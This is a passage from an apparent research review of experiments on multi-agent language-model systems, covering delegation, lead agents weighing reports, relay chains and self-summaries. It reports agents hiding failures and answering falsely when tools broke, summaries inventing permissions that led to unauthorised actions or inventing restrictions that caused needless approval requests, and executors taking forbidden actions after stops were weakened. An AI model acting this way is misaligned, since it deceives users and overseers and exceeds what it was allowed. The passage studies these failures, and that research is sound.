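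In one run, the user wanted the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5, the lead agent, asked its worker for the year of the most notable film with that title. The worker found the novel in its searches three times but guessed 1913, and the lead gave that as its answer. The lead needed the worker's evidence that the assignment was wrong. A single agent can make the same mistaken assumption, but the search results that contradict it stay in its context.

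Workers also failed to mention pages they couldn't open. When a website refused access to a page, single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. Leads can't work around obstacles they don't know about, which could explain the gap. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the affected items differed between the setups, and Stojanovska and colleagues give examples of unreported failures but don't count them.

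Leads rarely questioned or rejected a worker's correct answer, doing so for only 0.3% of correct answers about older facts and 0.2% of those about newer ones. In one case, a worker running on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016. The lead relied on its own incorrect date of 2022 and rejected the worker's answer, although the lead's instructions described the worker as a specialist in factual questions.

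Leads much more often assigned the same question again without comment. They did this after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about newer ones, almost the same as the rates for all answers (6.6% and 8.6%), so they were evidently not targeting the wrong answers. They saw only final answers, which gave them little basis for telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

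Stojanovska and colleagues tried two remedies. They first told agents not to repeat searches in slightly different words. With this instruction, the share of consecutive searches that were essentially the same fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

The researchers then told workers to report the address of every page they could not open, and tested this on the economic growth questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44% under forced delegation and from 43% to 51% under optional delegation, still far below the 89% it had reached as a single agent. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% under forced delegation and from 70% to 62% under optional delegation. Both the gains and the losses are uncertain, because each condition had only 30 prompts and the margins of error on the original scores were about 8 to 10 points either way. The instruction may also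 have been too narrow. The lead can learn from a list of unopened pages that a search ran into trouble, but not what the missing growth rate is or how well the worker's answer is supported.

The experiments did not test a rule that lead agents must always accept what workers report. Such a rule would have preserved the correct date for *A Gathering of Shadows*, but it would also have made the lead accept the worker's guess of 1913.

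## Experiments on the agent that turns reports into a conclusion

When Zhang and colleagues required the lead agent to delegate, only 24% of the contradictions they planted reached it with both figures present. Xie and colleagues instead gave the lead direct access to the evidence, to see what it does with it. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, puts all the reports and background documents in a folder and lets the lead open any of them. In the median run, the lead opened every file, so when its conclusion left something out, it had usually opened the file that contained it.

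### Three institutions

The tests are modeled on three institutions whose rules govern how a senior person treats other people's evidence. At ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, an area chair reads a paper's reviews and recommends whether to accept it, and a program chair then decides. Both are supposed to weigh the reviewers' arguments instead of counting votes. A US Supreme Court justice has to check the lawyers' claims against the case record. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee reports what witnesses told an inquiry, including their caveats.

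Xie and colleagues used real papers, cases and inquiries and altered the material the lead received. For the conference, they kept the paper and the authors' reply but replaced the reviews, so that either the majority or a lone dissenter wrote the detailed ones. For the court, they inserted a false statement about the case's history into one lawyer's argument and left the official record correct. For the committee, they added two limitations to one claim from each of two witnesses on opposite sides of the inquiry.

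Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 runs: 6,632 for the conference, 3,840 for the court and 1,920 for the committee. Each model worked under two prompts. The plain prompt gave only the role and the task, and the obligation prompt added a list of the role's duties. The results below come from the plain prompt until the discussion of the obligation prompt.

### Claims that lose their limitations

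Suppose a housing charity's submission to the committee test says that 60% of tenants waited more than a month for repairs. Before the test, one model rewrites the sentence to say that the figure is provisional and comes from a survey of 85 tenants, and a second model checks the rewrite. The lead, acting as committee chair, then reads this and all the other submissions and writes a report.

If the report says that 60% of tenants waited more than a month "according to provisional figures", the claim passes because it has kept one of its two limitations. If the report says only that 60% of tenants wait more than a month, the claim has lost both and counts towards limitation loss. If the figure doesn't appear, the claim isn't counted. Fixed text patterns give each claim a first label. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then classifies the passage and must quote it word for word. Its label replaces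 the first one only if the quotation is in the report.

Chairs cited 877 of the 1,920 altered claims and dropped both limitations from 410 of them, so limitation loss was 47%. It ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Before running the test, Xie and colleagues had decided to call a loss of 20% or more substantial.

Only 467 of the 1,920 claims (24%) reached the reader with at least one limitation attached. The rest aren't all failures, because a report on a large inquiry can reasonably leave out many claims, but the omissions affect how the models compare. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower limitation loss than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (34% against 48%), but it cited only a third of the claims, while DeepSeek cited about three-fifths. As a result, about 22% of all altered claims reached Sol's readers with a limitation, compared with 32% for DeepSeek.

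The figure of 47% depends heavily on who labels the claims. Three people labelled a sample of 200 claims without knowing Gemini's labels or which model had written each report. Their majority labels again gave a limitation loss of 47%, but the individual annotators' estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. The annotator with the lowest estimate had departed from the written guidelines. The other two still disagreed widely, with estimates of 46% and 83% after Xie and colleagues adjusted their labels to represent all the runs.

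If the chair writes that the charity "found some evidence" of delays, one careful reader may accept this as a trace of the provisional status and another may not. Xie and colleagues later tried narrower questions, such as whether each particular limitation survives. Two new annotators agreed on 9 of 12 claims, and after a third reader settled the other three, Gemini's labels matched on all 12. Twelve claims are far too few to establish how reliable Gemini's labels are. The 47% is more useful for comparing models and prompts under one grader than for estimating how often agents drop limitations.

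### One detailed dissenter against three vague reviewers

The conference test measures what a lead, here the program chair, does when one report contradicts the others. Xie and colleagues had a model write new reviews for 118 papers, of which the conference had accepted 58 and rejected 60. In the control version, three detailed reviews support the conference's real decision and one vague review opposes it. In the adversarial version, three vague reviews oppose the real decision and one detailed review supports it. Majority following is the share of adversarial cases in which the program chair sides with the three vague reviews.

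Program chairs sided with the majority of reviewers in 457 of 944 decisions, or 48%. An agent could also reach the majority's verdict while ignoring the reviews. When the same models read only the paper, they disagreed with the conference, and so matched the majority, 31% of the time. The reviews therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the 48%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Claude Opus 5's rate was 20% with or without the reviews, while GLM-5.3's rose from 25% with the paper alone to 71% with the reviews.

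The adversarial version changes the votes, the arguments and the level of detail together, so Xie and colleagues ran further tests to separate them. Removing every numerical score reduced how often chairs followed the majority by only 3 points, which suggests that they were not just averaging scores. When two detailed reviews opposed two vague ones, chairs favoured the detailed side. They agreed with it 51% of the time when it opposed the conference's decision, compared with the 31% expected from the paper alone. But in a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs sided with a vague majority against one detailed reviewer more often as the majority grew, from 28% of the time with two vague reviewers to 53% with three and 62% with four.

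Lead agents evidently notice detail, but several vague reports that agree can outweigh a detailed one. In the company sale, three workers might each read a document that repeats the seller's count of 400, while only the billing worker finds 340. The three reports would look like independent support for 400, even though they all relied on the seller's figure.

Having a second agent make the final decision hardly helped. The program chair had the paper and every review as well as the area chair's recommendation, so it had a second route to the evidence, as recommended in the theory of networks. It still agreed with the area chair in 933 of the 944 cases. It may have deferred to the area chair or interpreted the reviews in the same way.

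The lead may have been right to side with the majority, because the conference's decision could itself have been wrong. In a pilot on four papers, two annotators with machine learning expertise checked 16 points made by dissenters and 16 made by majority reviewers. One rated 13 of the dissenters' points and 10 of the majority's as accurate, and the other rated 11 and 5 as accurate. But judging the reviews as a whole, the first thought the majority was better grounded on all four papers, and the second thought so on three. The rate at which the lead followed the majority therefore measures how strongly the reports influenced it and can't be read as an error rate.

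A separate test used 119 papers whose reviewers had split three to one, and kept their real scores. Changing which side wrote the detailed reviews altered only 20 of 711 decisions. Chairs may pay little attention to argument quality once the votes are set, but the papers themselves may instead have kept the decisions stable, since the real majority usually agreed with the conference's decision.

### Errors the lead could check

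The planted errors in the court test concerned matters of record, most often what the lower court had decided. Judges repeated the false statement as fact in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) across both prompts. Three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted for 81 of these. The true rate may be lower, because a majority of the human annotators confirmed the error in only 5 of the 15 such rulings they checked. However, one annotator's labels implied a rate of 13%.

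This is the most encouraging result in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the judges checked the record. The cases are real Supreme Court cases, and a model may have learned their history in training. A lead agent assessing a small private company has no such knowledge. The judge's instructions were also to begin with the procedural history, where the planted error would matter, and the folder contained the correct version.

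A ruling can also get the fact right without reporting the conflict. With the plain prompt, 86% of rulings stated the correct fact but didn't mention that a lawyer had said otherwise, and only 9% named the error and rejected it. The 86% resemble the lead in the company sale that values the company on 340 customers without mentioning the conflict.

### What the obligation prompt changed

The obligation prompt gives each role five to seven duties. The area chair must judge arguments "by evidential quality, not by counting votes", and the program chair should override a recommendation that only counts votes. The committee chair must draw on all witnesses, address factual disagreements explicitly and distinguish "contested evidence and uncertainty from established findings". The committee chair's duties don't include keeping the limitations each witness stated, so a more specific instruction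 might be more effective.

The table gives limitation loss as a share of cited claims, majority following as a share of decisions in the adversarial cases, and error adoption as a share of rulings.

| Model | Limitation loss: plain | Limitation loss: obligation | Majority following: plain | Majority following: obligation | Error adoption: plain | Error adoption: obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
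| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 25% | 51% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | 26% | 47% | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 33% | 50% | 36% | 3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | 34% | 71% | 33% | 5% | 6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% | 42% | 43% | 23% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60% | 61% | 66% | 27% | 4% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 29% | 38% | 29% | 2% | 3% |
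| All eight | 47% | 33% | 48% | 28% | 3% | 3% |

Limitation loss fell from 47% to 33% (349 of 1,054 cited claims). Chairs also cited more of the altered claims (55%, up from 46%), so loss might have fallen only because they were citing different claims. Xie and colleagues therefore looked at the 723 claims that the same model cited under both prompts. Among these, loss fell from 46% to 33%, with chairs restoring limitations on 139 claims and newly dropping them from 51. The estimated improvement is smaller when human readers do the labelling. It is 8 points using the annotators' majority labels and zero using the labels of the annotator who departed from the guidelines.

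With the obligation prompt, majority following fell from 48% to 28% in the adversarial cases. Better judgement may not explain all of this fall, because agreement with the majority also fell in the control cases, from 99% to 91%, where the majority wrote the detailed reviews and supported the conference's decision. For GPT-5.6 Luna, agreement in the control cases fell from 97% to 83%. The prompt tells the program chair to decide independently, and a chair that relies more on its own reading of the paper would side less often with any majority. But this can't fully explain the result, because the fall was much larger in the adversarial cases. Chairs with the obligation prompt sided with the vague majority 28% of the time, but reached the same verdict 34% of the time from the paper alone, so the lone detailed reviewer may have persuaded some of them.

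In the court setting, the prompt listing duties barely changed how often judges adopted the error, but the share of rulings that named and rejected it rose from 9% to 25%. Claude Opus 5's share rose from 53% to 84%, while those of GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen stayed near zero. A list of duties can make some models disclose a conflict they would otherwise have resolved without mentioning it.

The effect also depends on the software that runs the agent. Xie and colleagues repeated 20 difficult cases per setting with two models, using a second program for each. In the original program, the obligation prompt did not reduce DeepSeek's limitation loss, which was 15 of 21 cited claims without the prompt and 19 of 26 with it. In DeepSeek's own program, the loss fell from 17 of 25 to 10 of 32. These counts are small, and repeating GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the original program produced noticeably different scores,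 so chance may explain part of the difference between programs.

Using a generally stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. GLM-5.3 ranks third among the eight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, but with the plain prompt it had the highest majority following and the third-highest limitation loss. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on the index and did best on both measures. The two rankings aren't strictly comparable, because the index uses each model's best setting, whereas the models ran at medium effort in RI-Bench.

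### Whether contrary evidence fares worse

All these losses could affect agreeing and opposing evidence equally. The committee test partly checks this, because in each inquiry one witness agrees with a historical reference, usually a summary of the inquiry's outcome, and one opposes it. With the plain prompt, chairs cited the agreeing witness's claim in 50% of reports and the opposing witness's claim in 41%. The 9-point difference has a 95% interval of about 2 to 16 points, so it is probably real but could be small.

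When chairs cited a claim, they were no more likely to drop its limitations if it came from an opposing witness. They dropped them 49% of the time for agreeing witnesses and 44% of the time for opposing ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, and a bias against contrary evidence would have made the rate higher for opposing witnesses.

The gap in citations is weak evidence of bias too. The folder did not include the inquiry's outcome, so a chair may have reached a different conclusion from the historical one, in which case the "opposing" witness agreed with the chair. Xie and colleagues also did not assign the witnesses to sides at random. A real committee may have sided with a witness because that witness had stronger or more relevant evidence, which a good chair would cite more often. The references are also rough, since 80 of the 120 are language model summaries and some are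 government responses instead of the committee's own conclusions.

Under the obligation prompt, the citation rates were 57% and 53%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The instruction to draw on all witnesses may have helped the opposing ones, but the gap could also have shrunk because the chair cited more of everything. A stronger test would reverse the direction of a single claim and leave the rest of the inquiry unchanged, for example by replacing the billing count of 340 with 460.

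In the other two settings, agents showed no general reluctance to deliver bad news. With the plain prompt, chairs followed 50% of the vague majorities that wanted to reject an accepted paper and 46% of those that wanted to accept a rejected one. Individual models did lean one way. Over both prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna followed 72% of the negative majorities but only 15% of the positive ones, while GLM-5.3-Flash followed 16% of the negative and 50% of the positive. In court, judges adopted the planted error equally often whether it came from the winning or the losing side.

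### The comparison RI-Bench lacks

RI-Bench has no matched test in which an agent handles the same evidence outside a hierarchy, so it can't show whether the hierarchy caused these failures. An agent summarising the submissions for its own use might drop just as many limitations. This is plausible because single agents in the delegation experiments also failed to report most of the conflicting pairs they had read.

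Xie and colleagues also fixed the reports in advance. Every model sees the same material, which makes the results easier to compare, but this setup rules out much of what a lead could do in practice. For example, the committee chair can't ask the charity how many tenants it surveyed, and the charity can't object when a draft overstates its findings. Experiments with live workers allow such exchanges.

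### When a contradiction arrives

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied lead agents that had to decide which of four workers' advice to act on. The tasks involved changes to a computer workspace that the lead could not inspect directly, and one worker's advice could be risky. The lead received no evidence contradicting any worker in 73.2% of tasks when it chose how many workers to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. These figures don't show that workers withheld evidence, because in some tasks they may have found nothing to contradict. Leads never reassigned the work when they received no contradicting evidence.

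In tasks where all four workers replied and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk carried through 13.4% of the time when the lead corrected course before its first action and 56.5% of the time when it did so afterwards. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a late correction can't restore a deleted file, for example. Mao and colleagues also didn't control when corrections happened, so the early ones may have involved more obvious problems.

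Leads also still preferred risky advice more often when the correction came from a model in the same family as the one that gave the advice (24.0% of tasks) than when it came from a model in another family (3.3%). A different kind of model may provide a more independent check, consistent with the earlier argument about shared errors, but the corrections may also have differed in quality. A language model labelled all these events. It agreed with experts in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs on whether the lead had acted on risky advice despite a contradiction, but that check did not separately test the labels for timing and source.

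Individual cases show more clearly how a lead can receive contradictory evidence and still go wrong. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts a long document into pieces and gives each to a worker. The lead sees none of the document and sends questions to all the workers at once. In one run, the lead had to name the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia. A worker first identified her as the daughter of King Heraclius II and the mother of Solomon II.

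The lead then asked about Elene's husband and received two relevant replies. One read "her husband was Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark". The other gave Solomon II's parents as Prince Archil and his wife Helene, a daughter of Heraclius II. The second reply contained the right answer, Prince Archil, but the lead had to recognise Helene as Elene and connect the reply with what it already knew. It chose Prince Nicholas because that reply answered the question directly.

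The worker that named Prince Nicholas had been reading about a Russian grand duchess called Elena. It could see only its own piece of the document and the lead's question, and it mistook her for the woman in the question. The lead had no reference to the passage's origin and could not easily tell who "her" meant. Li, Qiu and colleagues blame this separation for the lead's excessive trust in the short answer. A reply that named the grand duchess would have exposed the mistake, which is one reason faithful relay includes the source of the evidence.

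They call such failures occasional but give no rate. They also describe a run in which the lead handled a conflict well. The lead had to identify the French ace who flew an aircraft called *L'Oiseau Blanc*. Some workers named two pilots, Charles Nungesser and François Coli, one named only Coli, and one named a painter whose work had a similar title. The lead asked the workers about each pilot separately and correctly settled on Nungesser. The conflict was easier to see here because the workers gave short answers that disagreed, whereas the contradiction about Princess Elene lay in the details of a longer reply. The successful lead was also a larger model.

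An explicit objection doesn't always lead to a correction. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a team of agents responding to a simulated security breach. The lead agent had isolated the wrong machine. An analyst agent pointed this out, cited the log that identified the right one and asked the lead to change the decision. The lead answered, "I cannot authorize changing the lead desk's containment target." It did not dispute the evidence, and the final records still named the wrong machine. Better relaying would not have helped, because the lead had already received the contradictory evidence and treated the decision as outside its authority.

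## Experiments that pass a message through a series of agents

In the experiments on lead agents, evidence usually reached the lead in a single handoff, and the lead then had to judge it. In a relay chain, each agent sees only the previous agent's message, and no agent assigns work, compares reports or makes a decision. Any evidence missing at the end was therefore lost when an agent rewrote a message.

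Agents in these simple chains often have nothing to decide, so researchers can count the details that survive but can't always tell which ones the agents should have kept.

Perez and colleagues (2024) tracked properties such as toxicity and length as models repeatedly rephrased or continued texts. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that English documents became less factually accurate as models translated them into another language and back, up to 100 times.

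### A news story relayed 100 times

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed several kinds of text through chains of 100 agents. Each agent was an instance of Gemini 3.0 Flash with no memory of earlier steps, and each had the same instruction to share the "important parts" with the next agent.

One text was an invented news article of 195 words. In it, the Riverside city council has voted 6 to 3 to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. Councilman Robert Tran, who voted against the plan, expects delays and cost overruns and points to a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. A survey finds 62% of residents in favour and 27% opposed. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in the article, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges, and checked which remained after each transmission. They ran the chain 100 times.

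On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) survived 100 transmissions, in a text of about 50 words. Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 transmissions, which doesn't fit the formula of Liu and colleagues, in which each handoff removes the same fraction. With 8.8 details left after 100 transmissions, that formula would predict about 21 after 20, but the chains had only about 9.

The city's name survived in every chain and the council's name in half of them. Sums of money and quantities also lasted well. The vote count survived in 30% of chains, and dates 35% of the time. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges survived less than 25% of the time. At least half of them were lost within three transmissions, and at least half of the hedges were lost after just one.

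These fragile details contained most of the opposition to the project. Of the seven quotations, claims and hedges that Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked, five expressed doubts, such as Tran's warning about cost overruns. On average, the chains also kept fewer than one of the article's four percentages, so most chains can't have kept both the 62% in favour and the 27% against. Of the people who read a relayed version, 88% correctly gave the level of public support, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against the plan.

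One article can't show whether the agents dropped the doubts because they were doubts or because they were phrased as quotations and hedges. Another experiment helps to separate these explanations. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote texts containing two arguments for a policy and two against, and counted how many key phrases from each argument survived. The agents kept 19% of the key phrases from arguments for the policy and 20% from arguments against it. They kept 25% from the persuasive arguments and 14% from the weaker ones, but the persuasive arguments had little or no advantage when each argument was passed on alone. So the agents showed no general bias against the opposing side, but they tended to drop the less persuasive arguments when a text contained several. They could therefore still drop contradictory evidence that looks minor on its own, such as the billing count of 340.

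At the end of each chain, one more agent was told to share the text with a human reader. The number of details surviving from the news article hardly changed, going from 8.7 to 8.8. The last agent could not have recovered the missing details, because it saw only the 50 words the previous agent had written. Asking it for a fuller version would have encouraged it to make things up.

The rewrite for a human did change the tone of some texts. In a separate experiment, agents relayed emotional posts about a job change, and another model classified their tone. After 100 transmissions, 96% of the anxious posts still came across as anxious. After the rewrite for a human, only 27% did, and most of the others now sounded hopeful. The share of angry posts that still came across as angry fell from 94% to 59%, while the share of joyful posts that still came across as joyful rose from 89% to 92%. This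 resembles the finding that people are more reluctant to give bad news to the person it concerns than to a bystander. But the posts expressed feelings about a new job, so they are only weak evidence that a lead agent might soften an unwelcome finding when it writes to a user.

### How a tentative finding becomes a certain one

Suppose the billing worker in the company sale writes, "The records suggest that about 340 customers may still be active, though two months are missing." The next agent shortens this to "The records suggest about 340 active customers." A third writes, "The records show 340 active customers," and a fourth writes, "The company has 340 active customers." Each agent makes only a small change, but the fourth cannot tell that the worker was unsure.

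Ghafouri and Ferrara call this "certainty inflation" and infer that it happened in the news chains from how quickly hedges disappeared. The inference is weak because the claims they tracked disappeared about as quickly as the hedges. An agent that deletes a whole sentence removes its hedge without leaving a more certain claim behind.

They also measured certainty directly by writing ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, from very tentative to extremely confident, and scoring how certain each one sounded from 0 to 10. The original versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 transmissions, all ten scored close to 4.4, with the tentative versions gaining up to 1.8 points and the confident ones losing up to 2.6.

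After a long chain, a guess and a well-established result may sound equally reliable to a lead agent that has to choose between them, even though agents don't make every claim sound more certain. Human readers might not notice the change. Participants rated the relayed version of a tentative text as more credible than the original (4.4 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and thought its level of confidence was more appropriate.

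All these chains used the same model and an instruction that asked for the important parts without saying what they were important for. Other models or a more specific instruction might give different results.

### Stops that turn into caveats

Some findings forbid an action until someone resolves a problem. An agent can include such a finding in its message without making clear that it forbids the action. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with invented office tasks. In one task, a company wants to send a summary to an outside party before a deadline. A reviewing agent reads the full record and finds that the required security approval is missing, so nobody may send the summary yet. Another agent writes the handoff, and an executor acts on it without seeing the company's policy.

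In their example, the handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. The handoff omits what the next agent must do about the missing approval, but a check that only looked for a mention of the approval would pass it.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations, and in every run the reviewer had correctly identified the stop. Sun and colleagues then varied the conditions on the handoff. They counted a stop as preserved if the forbidden action still depended on resolving the problem. In the matched controls, the handoff stated the stop explicitly.

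| Condition | Runs | Stop preserved | Stop weakened or lost (95% interval) | Executor chose the forbidden action (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | 72 or 120 each | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Summarising over several stages | 72 | 2.8% | 97.2% (93.3–100.0) | 31.9% (25.0–37.5) |
| Repeated agreement that the risk is low | 72 | 23.6% | 76.4% (71.9–80.6) | 33.3% (28.9–37.2) |
| Apparent consensus in a single handoff | 120 | 65.0% | 35.0% (33.3–37.5) | 25.0% (19.8–30.6) |
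| Approval left for the next agent to settle | 120 | 23.3% | 76.7% (70.0–82.3) | 60.8% (56.0–65.7) |

Summarising tended to remove the details that made the stop effective, such as who could approve the action or what to do in the meantime. After repeated agreement, the reviewer's objection, though still correct, came across as a reservation within a group that seemed to have settled the matter. In one case, an expired exception became a precedent for going ahead, and the next agent had to escalate only if doubts remained.

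Weakening a stop didn't always lead to the forbidden action. Summarising over several stages weakened more stops than leaving the approval to the next agent, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The action rates also depend on the executor's instructions, which told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat block the action. A more suspicious executor would have taken the forbidden action less often when given the same handoffs.

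Because Sun and colleagues chose the conditions, the percentages show how easily a stop can be weakened or lost under pressure, not how often this happens in ordinary work. Models differed widely. With all conditions combined, Qwen3.5-397B weakened or lost 16% of stops, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with extended reasoning turned off, weakened or lost 70%. In a smaller set of runs, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened only 3%. The format of the handoff also mattered, as summaries with a fixed structure preserved 72% of stops.

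The summarising and repeated-agreement conditions also had one model write every stage in a single response, rather than relaying a message between separate agents. The losses are striking because the model still had the original finding in its context when it wrote the final handoff, but separate agents might lose more or less.

### Rules that the record contradicts

An agent can also add things to a message. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves. When a long task fills an agent's context, the software can have the model write a summary, then discard most of the history and have the model continue from the summary. Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. The agent that continues is in effect a new recipient, because it knows about the earlier work only through the summary.

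Chu gave agents invented tasks, such as updating customer records or publishing reports, and kept a ledger of which actions the rules allowed, prohibited or allowed only with approval. In one run, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder and then withdrew his approval. The agent wrote in its summary that the approval would still be valid once a maintenance window opened. The next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs, but in none when Chu replaced that sentence with neutral filler.

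The opposite error occurred after the system rejected an agent's request to publish release notes to the wrong target. The agent wrote in its summary that it needed approval to publish the notes, although the ledger allowed it to publish them to the correct target without approval.

Such errors were uncommon. On new test tasks, Chu found false restrictions in 1.2% of 1,044 summaries by the small model Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b, also a small model. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. Among larger models, Qwen3-235B had rates of 1.7% for restrictions and 0.9% for permissions, while Kimi K2.6 had 0.3% and 0%. The true rates could be higher, because two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read only the summaries that a set of rules flagged as suspicious, and any errors the rules missed went uncounted. Two people who checked a sample also found more errors than the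 Claude copies did.

Added rules are a failure of relay because the recipient relies on the message to learn what the record contains and can't tell an agent's guess from a real instruction. A false permission can also conceal contradictory evidence. Of 42 false permissions in the test tasks, 18 followed a withdrawal that the agent had seen, and only 5 of those 18 summaries mentioned it. Another 21 followed a remark by someone who had no power to approve anything, which the agent passed on but left out that the speaker lacked this power.

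To test whether the added sentences changed what successors did, Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff and ran the successor again with those sentences replaced. Removing false permissions reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 24 to 7 out of 120. Successors with the full history took no unauthorised actions in those tasks. But Chu chose to combine these runs after seeing other results, and in a later set the number fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48, which could easily be due to chance.

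Removing false restrictions had no clear effect in Chu's planned test. Successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 without the restriction. In a follow-up on new tasks, requests fell somewhat more, from 121 to 106 of 156 runs, but the effect depended heavily on one model and a few tasks. When Chu instead wrote in the correct permission, including the allowed target, successors in the planned test asked in only 43 runs. The missing target may therefore have caused more of the unnecessary requests than the added restriction did.

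Many of the false restrictions in Chu's development tasks seem to have begun as guesses the agent made while working, before it wrote a summary. The agents' instructions included a vague sentence about some actions needing approval. Replacing it with a sentence about where the requirements came from cut the share of test-task summaries with false restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%.

The models that Fox and colleagues tested noticed added errors far more reliably than missing facts, so additions should be easier to catch than omissions. But the checker needs the original history, and the summary is meant to let the next agent work without it.

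### An outage that lost its cause

In a Strange Loop Canon blog post, *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, Rohit Krishnan describes an informal simulation in which separate agents produced a similar result through ordinary office work. Five agents ran the operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance departments of an invented service company. An important customer, Clearwater Medical, had an outage, and evidence about it arrived over several rounds.

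Part of the cause was a decision to hold an approval. The finance agent described the problem as "release timing" and didn't mention the decision. The engineering agent read that account and wrote about the sequence of the release, which moved the explanation further from the decision. The operations agent read engineering's version, changed the work order to "monitoring" and added a note about a handoff. Each account suited its author's role, but by round 6 the cause had disappeared from the company's records. The billing system also showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger a credit and a review.

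Decisive evidence had reached all five agents around round 5, but they wrote five more accounts and kept their existing explanation. A relay chain can explain how the cause disappeared, but not why the agents failed to restore it once they had the evidence. Krishnan suspects they preferred their earlier accounts and were unwilling to go beyond their assigned roles. Pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference.

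A single agent working through the same scenario did not drift from the facts, which suggests that the model could handle the evidence when one agent was responsible for all of it. But the comparison changes two things at once, since the single agent received no accounts from colleagues and had no narrow role to protect.

Krishnan names no models and gives no number of runs, so the case shows only that this kind of failure can happen. He tried several scenarios that did not produce the failure and revised the setting until one did. In some of those attempts, the agents did better when they could see the raw evidence early and when they were instructed to revise outdated explanations. Giving every role access to the same lasting memo also made the problem too easy, perhaps because the agents no longer had to depend on one another's versions.

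### From 100 transmissions to one or two

Deployed systems often have only one or two handoffs. In a system with a lead agent and workers, a worker rewrites the evidence in its report, and the lead rewrites it again in the conclusion the user sees. The state of a text after 100 transmissions is therefore a poor guide to what such a system loses. Ghafouri and Ferrara's tests with human readers have the same limitation, because participants read either the original text or one from the end of a chain.

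The early steps of the chains are more relevant. At least half the hedges in the news article disappeared at the first transmission, so even one handoff can remove much of the stated uncertainty that a lead needs to weigh conflicting reports. Sun and colleagues also compared procedures with different numbers of simulated stages, with 48 runs each. A light summary in one stage preserved 75% of stops and led to no forbidden actions. A normal handoff in two stages preserved none, and executors chose the forbidden action in 54% of runs. The two procedures also differed in wording and format, so the extra stage may not have caused the whole difference.

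A real lead agent can tell the worker what it needs to know, ask a follow-up question or perhaps open the source itself. A relay chain removes these protections, but long chains can still arise when an agent on a lengthy task repeatedly rewrites its notes from earlier notes.

A single real handoff may also remove much more text than one step in these experiments does. The 195-word article about the libraries shrank to 50 words only after many transmissions, while a worker agent may have to reduce hundreds of pages to a few paragraphs in one step.

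## Experiments on agents that must report failure

An agent that can't finish its task has to report on itself, whereas the agents in a relay chain pass on information about something else, such as a council's vote or a missing approval. If the billing worker in the company sale can't open the last sheet of the records, a second worker reading the seller's presentation can't reveal the problem. Only the billing worker's action log shows what it did, and the lead agent usually receives just the report.

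Employees who must report a failure may worry about how they look, which is one proposed explanation of the MUM effect. Agents may leave failures out because their training rewarded reports that look complete. Three experiments measure how often agents admit failures, and in all three the final report goes to a human user, not another agent.

### Tasks that no agent could complete

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used fault injection, deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that involved reading or downloading a file, and made each task go wrong in one of five ways. The instructions never encouraged the agents to lie. The models date from 2024 and 2025, with Llama 3.1 among the oldest and GPT-5 among the newest, so the results may not hold for current models.

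GPT-5 also judged the final reports. A report generally counted as honest if it admitted the problem or disclosed where its answer came from. The percentages below are shares of the tasks with each fault.

| Fault | What counts as a false report | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool is broken | Answers without admitting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
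| File lacks the information needed | Answers without admitting the gap | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| File is unreadable, but a similarly named one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
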